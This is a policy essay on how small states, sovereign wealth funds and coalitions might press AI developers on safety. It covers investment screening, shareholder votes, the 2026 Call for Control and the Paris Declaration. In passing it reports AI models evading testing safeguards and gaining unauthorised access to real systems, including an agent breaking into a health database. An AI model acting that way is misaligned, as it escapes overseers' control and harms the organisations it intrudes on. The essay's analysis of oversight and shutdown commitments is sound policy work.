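The US government can block an investor that asks for too much. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American company. If the company has critical technology or sensitive personal data, CFIUS can also review a small stake that comes with any of these rights:

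- a seat on the board, or a right to observe its meetings
- access to important technical information that is not public
- a say in decisions about the technology or data

The committee can demand changes to the deal, and the president can block or reverse it. A passive investment without such rights normally avoids review.

The rights that would most help a fund influence safety are also the ones that trigger a review. The review can take months, and a developer with plenty of willing investors has little reason to wait. A fund could still ask the developer to publish more test results or to hire an outside auditor that both governments accept. Neither would give the fund secret technical information or a vote on the company's decisions.

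The screening also gives Washington leverage over the fund's home government. A dispute over one deal could spread to the chip approvals that Stargate UAE depends on.

### Returns and the interest in speed

State funds exist mainly to make money. Norway's oil fund aims to safeguard and build wealth for current and future generations (Norges Bank Investment Management, *The fund*, 2017). Abu Dhabi's MGX also has to satisfy outside investors. It raised nearly $50 billion for its first AI fund, and *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi had never before relied on outside investors in this way. The investors include pension funds (卜, *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*). Pension fund managers would probably object if MGX accepted lower returns for the sake of Emirati foreign policy.

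A stake also gives its owner a reason to want the developer to grow quickly. GIC's 1% of Anthropic was worth about $17 billion after the first day of trading. If news of a delayed model cut the share price by 5%, GIC would lose about $850 million on paper. That loss would add to *L*, the state's own loss, in the second condition for leverage. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down alone. This would increase the conflict between the state's financial interest and its interest in safety.

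Funds that own shares in many companies have a financial reason to support safety rules that bind every AI developer. A slowdown at one developer moves customers to its competitors, so MGX, which owns shares in Anthropic and two other developers, would lose less from a rule that bound all three than from one that bound only Anthropic. Norway's fund has a stronger reason to support such rules, because its roughly $2 trillion is spread so widely that an AI disaster that hurt the whole economy would damage nearly everything it owns.

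Suppose a safety measure lowered Alphabet's value by 1%, or $44 billion. A fund with 1% of the company would lose $440 million. If a disaster would cost the same fund $400 billion, a fifth of its portfolio, the measure would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of that disaster by

$440 million / $400 billion ≈ 0.11 percentage points

The figures are invented, and nobody can measure such a small change in the risk. But a fund with a duty to seek returns could use this reasoning to support safety measures without breaking its mandate.

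### Norway's fund votes in public

Unlike MGX and GIC, Norway's fund generally cannot invest in private companies. It buys small stakes in thousands of listed ones and may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in any of them. It will probably become an Anthropic shareholder when the index it follows adds the company.

The fund tells companies what it expects of them and then votes accordingly. In 2023 it published its views on responsible AI, in which it asks boards to take responsibility for how their companies use AI, explain their systems and manage the risks. It publishes its votes five days before each general meeting, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Vår stemmegivning*. This gives other investors time to follow its example, and that influence can matter more than the fund's own votes.

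In June 2026, Norway's sovereign wealth fund went against management's advice and backed a shareholder proposal at Alphabet for a report on how governments could use Google's cloud and AI services for surveillance, censorship and targeting. The more than 40 investors behind the proposal held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of the company (Nolan 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). The fund owns a little over 1%, at least twenty times as much, and its support gave the campaign momentum. The organisers expected to lose because the founders control the vote, but they hoped the pressure would lead Alphabet to review its practices anyway.

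The fund has also been outvoted at other companies. In early 2024 it supported a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI, which failed with 37.5% of the votes. In December 2025 it voted for a report on the risks of Microsoft's business in countries with serious human rights problems, and against Satya Nadella's re-election as chairman. It lost both votes, although its 1.35% stake in Microsoft was worth about $50 billion. These proposals asked for information about how customers or the company itself use technology, not for tests of a new model or a limit on training.

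A shareholder proposal can succeed without a majority if the board would rather publish a report than face the same vote every year. Microsoft has no founder who can outvote all the other shareholders, so a proposal for outside checks on its safety tests might win enough support to worry the board. Norway's sovereign wealth fund could file such a proposal or announce early that it would support one.

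Selling shares would put less pressure on a company. When the fund sells Alphabet shares, another investor buys them and Alphabet loses no money, though the share price may dip. The fund also loses the votes attached to those shares. Politics also makes the threat to sell hard to believe. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules, partly because a strict reading might have forced the fund to sell the largest American technology companies. *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* (Schjerva, 2026) argues that Google, Microsoft and Tesla may now be largely protected from exclusion.

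### Has any fund won a safety commitment?

The funds' public statements mention safety only in general terms. GIC (2026) praised Anthropic for "setting a new standard for safety, performance, and scale" when it led the company's February round. MGX said that its investment would support research on safety and on how models produce their answers. Anthropic was already doing both kinds of research, so neither statement is evidence that a fund changed the company's plans. A secret side letter could contain more, but a fund that had won a significant concession would have good reason to announce it.

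GIC had its best opportunity in February, when it was leading a funding round in a private company and could negotiate the terms. MGX may still have a comparable opportunity at OpenAI, which has been preparing for a possible listing. MGX has invested in OpenAI repeatedly, and before investing again it could ask the company to notify the Emirati cyber security agency of serious incidents. This would be a small burden on OpenAI and would not require a board seat. If OpenAI refused, MGX would have to decide whether the notices were worth giving up the investment.

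## Acting together with other states

Several small states have looked for partners because OpenAI can replace a single investor and the US government can wait out a single supplier. In September 2026 Norway and Finland launched a public call for control of frontier AI with 18 other countries, including the Netherlands, Singapore and the UAE. The group has issued texts and held meetings, but its members have not threatened to withhold anything together.

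### What states gain by combining

States acting together can put more of a company's revenue at risk than one state can alone. Singapore's share of world output suggests that it provides only about 0.5% of OpenAI's revenue. On the same basis, the twenty countries that launched the call would account for roughly 15%, or about $7.5 billion a year. If the rest of the EU joined them, the share would be about a quarter.

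A group can also control several chokepoints that depend on each other. If Germany joined the Netherlands, for example, the Dutch would no longer have to fear losing the German parts in ASML's EUV machines. The two countries would still need American parts, but the United States also depends on the finished machines for its chips.

Partners also make retaliation more expensive. American tariffs on Norwegian fish would barely affect American shoppers, but tariffs on twenty countries would raise many prices at once. Under a 2023 law, the EU can respond with tariffs or limits on market access when another country uses trade or investment to coerce a member state. The law protects the Netherlands but not Norway, Switzerland, Singapore or the UAE.

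### How a superpower can break up a coalition

Suppose, using invented figures, that four states ask a superpower to make its developers give the states' testers four weeks with each new model. Agreeing would cost the superpower $1 billion. Each state supplies something whose loss would cost the superpower $300 million. Each state values the tests at $150 million and would lose $50 million by withholding its supplies. The superpower would retaliate, doing $200 million of harm in total.

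A state acting alone would lose $250 million for tests worth $150 million, so nobody would believe its threat. Four states sharing the retaliation equally would lose $100 million each, and together they could cost the superpower $1.2 billion. Their threat is believable, and carrying it out would cost the superpower more than agreeing would, so the superpower has a reason to give in.

However, the superpower has a cheaper option. It can offer one of the four members a deal on chips that costs it $200 million and is worth the same to that member. The member gains more from the deal than from the tests, so it leaves. The other three can impose losses of only $900 million, less than the $1 billion that granting their request would cost, so the superpower refuses and they get nothing.

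Adding members can solve the problem if each member loses the benefit of the tests when it leaves. If ten such states join, the superpower has to win over seven of them before the rest are too weak. At just over $150 million each, that costs more than $1.05 billion, so agreeing is cheaper. But if the tests mainly lead developers to fix faults for users everywhere, a departing member expects the other nine to win that benefit without it, and it might leave for $10 million. If seven members think this way, the superpower can break the coalition for $70 million.

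| Invented coalition | Who must leave | Price per departing member | Total cost to the superpower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 members | 1 | Just over $150m | Just over $150m | Coalition breaks |
| 10 members, everyone benefits | 7 | Perhaps $10m | $70m | Coalition breaks |
| 10 members, only members benefit | 7 | Just over $150m | Over $1.05bn | Superpower agrees |

A coalition is therefore more stable if it asks for something it can keep from outsiders, such as test results or incident warnings that go only to its members. A slowdown would protect every country, so a coalition asking for one would have more trouble staying together. Even a members-only benefit requires trust, because a state that hears seven others have already made deals would see nothing to gain by staying. A false rumour could start a collapse.

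The superpower can also offer a state relief from a threat of its own making. Washington already deals with these states one at a time. The Netherlands is trying to soften the MATCH Act, Singapore is negotiating over access to chips, and the Emirati company G42 needs a new approval by April 2027. Each government would be tempted to settle privately, and none has promised the others not to.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

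Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published their appeal on 21 September 2026, at the start of a week of UN meetings in New York. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. The leaders point to AI systems that have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They make three requests:

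1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
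3. UN member states should build on existing arrangements and explore creating an international institution. It would be able to set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The first signatories came from Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, Spain, the Netherlands, Moldova, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the UAE, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Africa. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries, apparently including von der Leyen. Later reports give 21 or 22 countries because the text stayed open for others to sign.

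Switzerland is the only one of the five main small states missing from the first list. The absence of larger states matters more. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), so the countries that host the leading developers had accepted none of the requests.

Press accounts make the Call sound stricter than it is. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as a call for binding international government oversight in place of self-regulation by companies. The Call does not use the word "binding", and it applies "mandatory" to testing under protocols that the companies themselves are to develop. No government promises to require testing by law, and UN members are only to "explore" a new institution. The Call sets no deadline and no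 penalty for a company that ignores it.

This mildness helps explain why the signatories are so varied. Kazakhstan and the UAE gave up almost nothing by signing, and they did not have to abandon a deal with Washington or Beijing. For the same reason, neither the United States nor any developer loses anything by refusing. The Call is a request with no leverage behind it, though its signatories could add some later.

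### From the Call to an incident-reporting pilot

Singapore soon took a narrower version of the second request to the companies. On 13 October its coordinating minister for national security, K Shanmugam, said he had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others. According to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026), the main request from Singapore and many other countries was immediate transparency, so that governments know in real time what has happened. The countries also wanted early warning of incidents. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian health database.

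"We are all now dependent on these major tech companies," Shanmugam said, and countries have to work with them. That dependence leaves governments little room to threaten the companies. The next day Anthropic signed its memorandum with Singapore. The memorandum covers incident response, but it is an agreement with one country and gives the other governments no right to a warning.

Norway and Finland brought the group together again on 28 October, in an online leaders' meeting with 22 countries and the European Commission. There, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share. They would then work out how to collect and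 exchange that information securely, and use the experience to decide whether a wider system is worth having.

Wong compared this to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. He pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments that use the models also run into serious failures. Many of these failures cause no harm, so existing reporting rules don't cover them. The pilot could cover the near misses that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act leave out.

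It could also start without a developer's permission, because a hospital or bank can report what it has seen to its own government. Pooling those reports would reveal a rare fault much sooner. If a particular fault appears at random about once a year among one country's users, that country waits a year on average for its first report. In twenty countries with similar use, the average wait for the first report anywhere is

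365 / 20 ≈ 18 days

The other nineteen governments could then warn their hospitals before the fault reached them. Governments could reserve these warnings for countries that contribute reports, which would give members a reason to stay.

Users can report only what they see, though. When OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face during an internal test in July, no customer would have noticed anything wrong with ChatGPT. To learn about such cases, the pilot would need reports from developers or copies of the reports that American and European authorities receive. Companies will also hesitate to admit failures to a group of governments unless those governments keep the reports confidential and out of lawsuits. Aviation authorities have spent decades building trust that they will do so.

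Wong suggested dividing the group's work among small sets of countries from different regions, each developing a practical tool. A few willing states could then begin without waiting for twenty governments to agree. He also urged members to build on existing efforts rather than duplicate them. That could make it easier for the Netherlands to join the pilot, since the State Department has considered barring members of its Pax Silica alliance from rival initiatives. By early December no government had announced that the pilot had begun.

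Norway has found another forum for the Call. It will chair digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027 and will make frontier AI safety its top priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). At the Copenhagen meeting where Norway announced this, the ministers also agreed that the region relies too heavily on a few digital providers. This small group could be a good place to try out shared incident categories, since several members signed the Call.

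The latest step was a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Call. The ministry gave the summit's main message as human-centred, well-governed AI whose benefits reach more people, which is much vaguer than a request for tests before release.

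### What developers promised in Paris

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought companies into the discussion on 9 November by hosting a meeting of about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, most of whom attended by video. The meeting produced a declaration that France calls the Paris Call and the Dutch government calls the Paris Declaration. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

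Developers of frontier models commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer whose existing practice is to show its unreleased models to nobody outside the company could therefore argue that it is keeping the commitment on evaluation.

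The promise on shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to set up mechanisms that can stop models within their control, including during training and internal use. That covers the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. It does not cover copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. The declaration also does not specify who can order a shutdown, what should trigger one, or how an outsider could check that the mechanism works.

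In their remaining, softer commitments, developers acknowledge the danger of removing a model's safeguards and recognise the importance of continuous risk management, internal attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour from models, and protection for their own researchers. They say they are working on clear governance with independent oversight. Policymakers commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels, and recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

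All signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. This second commitment would add little in a country with few binding standards, such as Singapore or Switzerland.

| Subject | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November |
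|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Companies should make testing before release mandatory and give evaluators enough access | Developers support independent evaluation where appropriate, in line with existing practice |
| Serious incidents | Governments should share reports | Signatories see value in better reporting and in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
| International institution | UN members should explore creating one | No new institution |
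| Shutdown | No specific request | Developers commit to have a mechanism for models they control |

The Call's central demand on testing became optional within seven weeks. This suggests how much a request may be weakened once the other side has to agree to it. The comparison between the Call and the Declaration is not quite fair, because governments wrote the Call as a list of what they wanted, while companies had to sign the Declaration.

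Some signatories had already promised more. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral AI were among them. The Paris Declaration refers to the Seoul commitments but does not repeat that promise or set a common limit on risk.

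### Who signed the Paris Declaration

The Dutch government lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names only six of the states, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. It adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society groups. The declaration was still open to new endorsements, which explains some of the differences between lists. The text also varies slightly, as the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian version does not.

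Singapore and the UAE are not on the Dutch list, though both signed the September Call. Neither absence has an obvious explanation. The American chip rule that affected Singapore came a week after the Paris meeting, so it cannot have been the reason. Fear of upsetting Washington does not convincingly explain the UAE's absence, because Bahrain also depends on American protection and signed both texts. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

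The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, however. Stanciuc also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth. A developer that signed and delayed a model to keep its promises could lose business to one that had not signed. This gives the signatories a reason to interpret "where appropriate" loosely.

### Singapore's idea of a UN convention

Singapore has raised the possibility of an agreement more formal than a declaration. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that governments should explore all options, including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He offered no draft and asked for no vote, although Garekar's headline calls this a proposal. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework.

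A framework convention is a treaty in which governments agree on principles, regular meetings and usually a secretariat. They negotiate specific limits later, often in separate treaties called protocols, which each country can decline to join. This makes the first agreement easy, but the limits may take years. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, and the first binding emission targets took effect in 2005 without the United States.

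Governments moved faster on the ozone layer. They adopted a framework convention in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-damaging chemicals, took effect less than four years later. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so a country that left or refused to join would lose trade. An AI treaty could similarly restrict exports of chipmaking machines to non-members. But if the United States refused to join, the members would have to threaten it with the loss of ASML's machines, and they would face all the difficulties that the Dutch government faces now.

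Even the ozone timetable, about 45 months from the convention to the protocol's entry into force, would be slow for AI. If the supply of new AI computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow 32-fold in that time. Negotiators would have to write rules that still made sense for much more capable models, or let a technical body update the rules without a new treaty.

Balakrishnan suggested an international institution with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which mainly coordinates technical standards and radio frequencies, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also sends inspectors to check that countries keep their nuclear promises. Common standards would be easier to obtain than inspections, since many companies already want them and inspections would need the consent of the United States and China. On 12 October Wong called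 for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and tighten its requirements over time (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*).

At the G7 summit in June, AI executives discussed a rival idea, a forum for global standards that the United States might lead (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested it. The main American developers would be more likely to follow such a forum's standards, but small states would have less say in them. Balakrishnan insists that any lasting arrangement must give every state a real stake, including those without advanced models or much money.

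Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that "it is too late to call for a halt," citing the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that frontier companies stand to make. He asked instead for testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. Singapore is therefore a plausible partner for incident reports or common tests, but very unlikely to join a coalition that demands a ban.

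### A plan to force a ban on superintelligence

ControlAI, a campaign group, and Conjecture, an AI company in London, have proposed that middle powers form a coalition to press for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Leicht describes the coalition's means of pressure as an open threat to sabotage the critical digital infrastructure of a former ally, the United States. Sabotage would be a hostile act against another country, which goes well beyond refusing an export licence, something a government does under its own law on its own territory.

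Leicht regards the plan as an all-in strategy with no way to back out. A coalition that has threatened a superpower's infrastructure can hardly return to ordinary relations if its demands are refused, and it may suffer retaliation even if it never carries out the threat. A coalition that asks for incident reports, by contrast, can accept half of what it wants and try again a year later. Many of these governments are also short of money and struggling to keep their standing in the world, and Leicht doubts that they would risk so much on a global mission.

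Members of the coalition would also have what Leicht calls "great rewards for defection". A ban would protect both members and non-members, as in the second row of the table of invented coalitions. Washington could offer one government chips, security guarantees or access to models to leave, and that government could still hope that the others would win the ban. The members would have very different politics and different reasons to fear the United States. Americans would see the plan as an attempt to regulate their economy without asking their voters, and Leicht expects their anger to make ordinary safety treaties harder to obtain.

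ControlAI and Conjecture could answer that no deal on chips compensates a country for its own destruction. If superintelligence threatens everyone, a member that sells its loyalty also sells its own safety. This is the best reply to the point about defection, and its force depends on two estimates. Suppose a state believes that a ban would remove a 1% risk of losing $1 trillion, roughly a year's output for the Netherlands. It also believes that there is a one in ten chance that the ban will fail if it leaves. Staying is then worth

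0.01 × 0.1 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion

before the state subtracts the cost of a confrontation. A superpower could easily offer more than that. If the state puts the risk at 20% and thinks that its departure would certainly sink the ban, staying is worth $200 billion, and hardly any offer would be large enough. A government that expected to lose its whole future, and more than one year's output, would put the value higher still. The reply therefore works for governments that already consider disaster likely and themselves indispensable. Few leaders have said anything of the kind, and the September Call does not even ask for a slowdown.

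Leicht concedes that if the next few years go badly enough for countries in the chip supply chain, they might feel they have no choice but to use their leverage. A government could accept this and still reject sabotage, since withholding machines or services would put pressure on Washington with less danger of war.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, instead propose a treaty that would stop dangerous research while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. Because the parties would not trust each other, much of the design concerns verification. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Small states could contribute without threatening anyone, for example by providing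 inspectors whom both superpowers accept.

### What has changed since September

Official language has changed the most. Leaders of countries including Kenya and Germany have now asked for testing before release and independent evaluation, and the Paris Declaration cites the Call as part of the groundwork for its commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have accepted in writing that they need a way to stop a model during training. A Norwegian or Dutch official who asks one of these companies about shutdown can now point to what it signed, which is useful even though no court would enforce it.

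Changes in procedure are fewer and mostly still plans. Norway and Britain also plan to look for ways their separate initiatives can support each other in international forums, according to the Cabinet Office's account of their non-binding November statement on AI. The international testing network, which existed long before the Call, offers a place to develop common methods. The shared repository, the standard format for results and the incident-reporting pilot will become working procedures only when someone uses them.

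No developer is known to have changed its conduct because of the Call or the Declaration. On 16 September, five days before the Call, OpenAI announced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models act against their instructions or evade oversight. It also released six reports of worrying behaviour. Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run three weeks after the Paris meeting, but gave its own security and alignment work as the reason. Both steps may reflect the same public concern that moved the governments, so it is hard to credit either to diplomacy.

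Asking about the shutdown promise is the easiest way to find out whether the texts can affect companies' conduct. Norway could ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, on behalf of the Nordic and Baltic countries, when they last tested their shutdown mechanisms and how long it took to stop a training run. Answering would take the companies little effort and reveal no model weights. If one of them ran its first drill in order to answer, the coalition would have changed a frontier developer's conduct.
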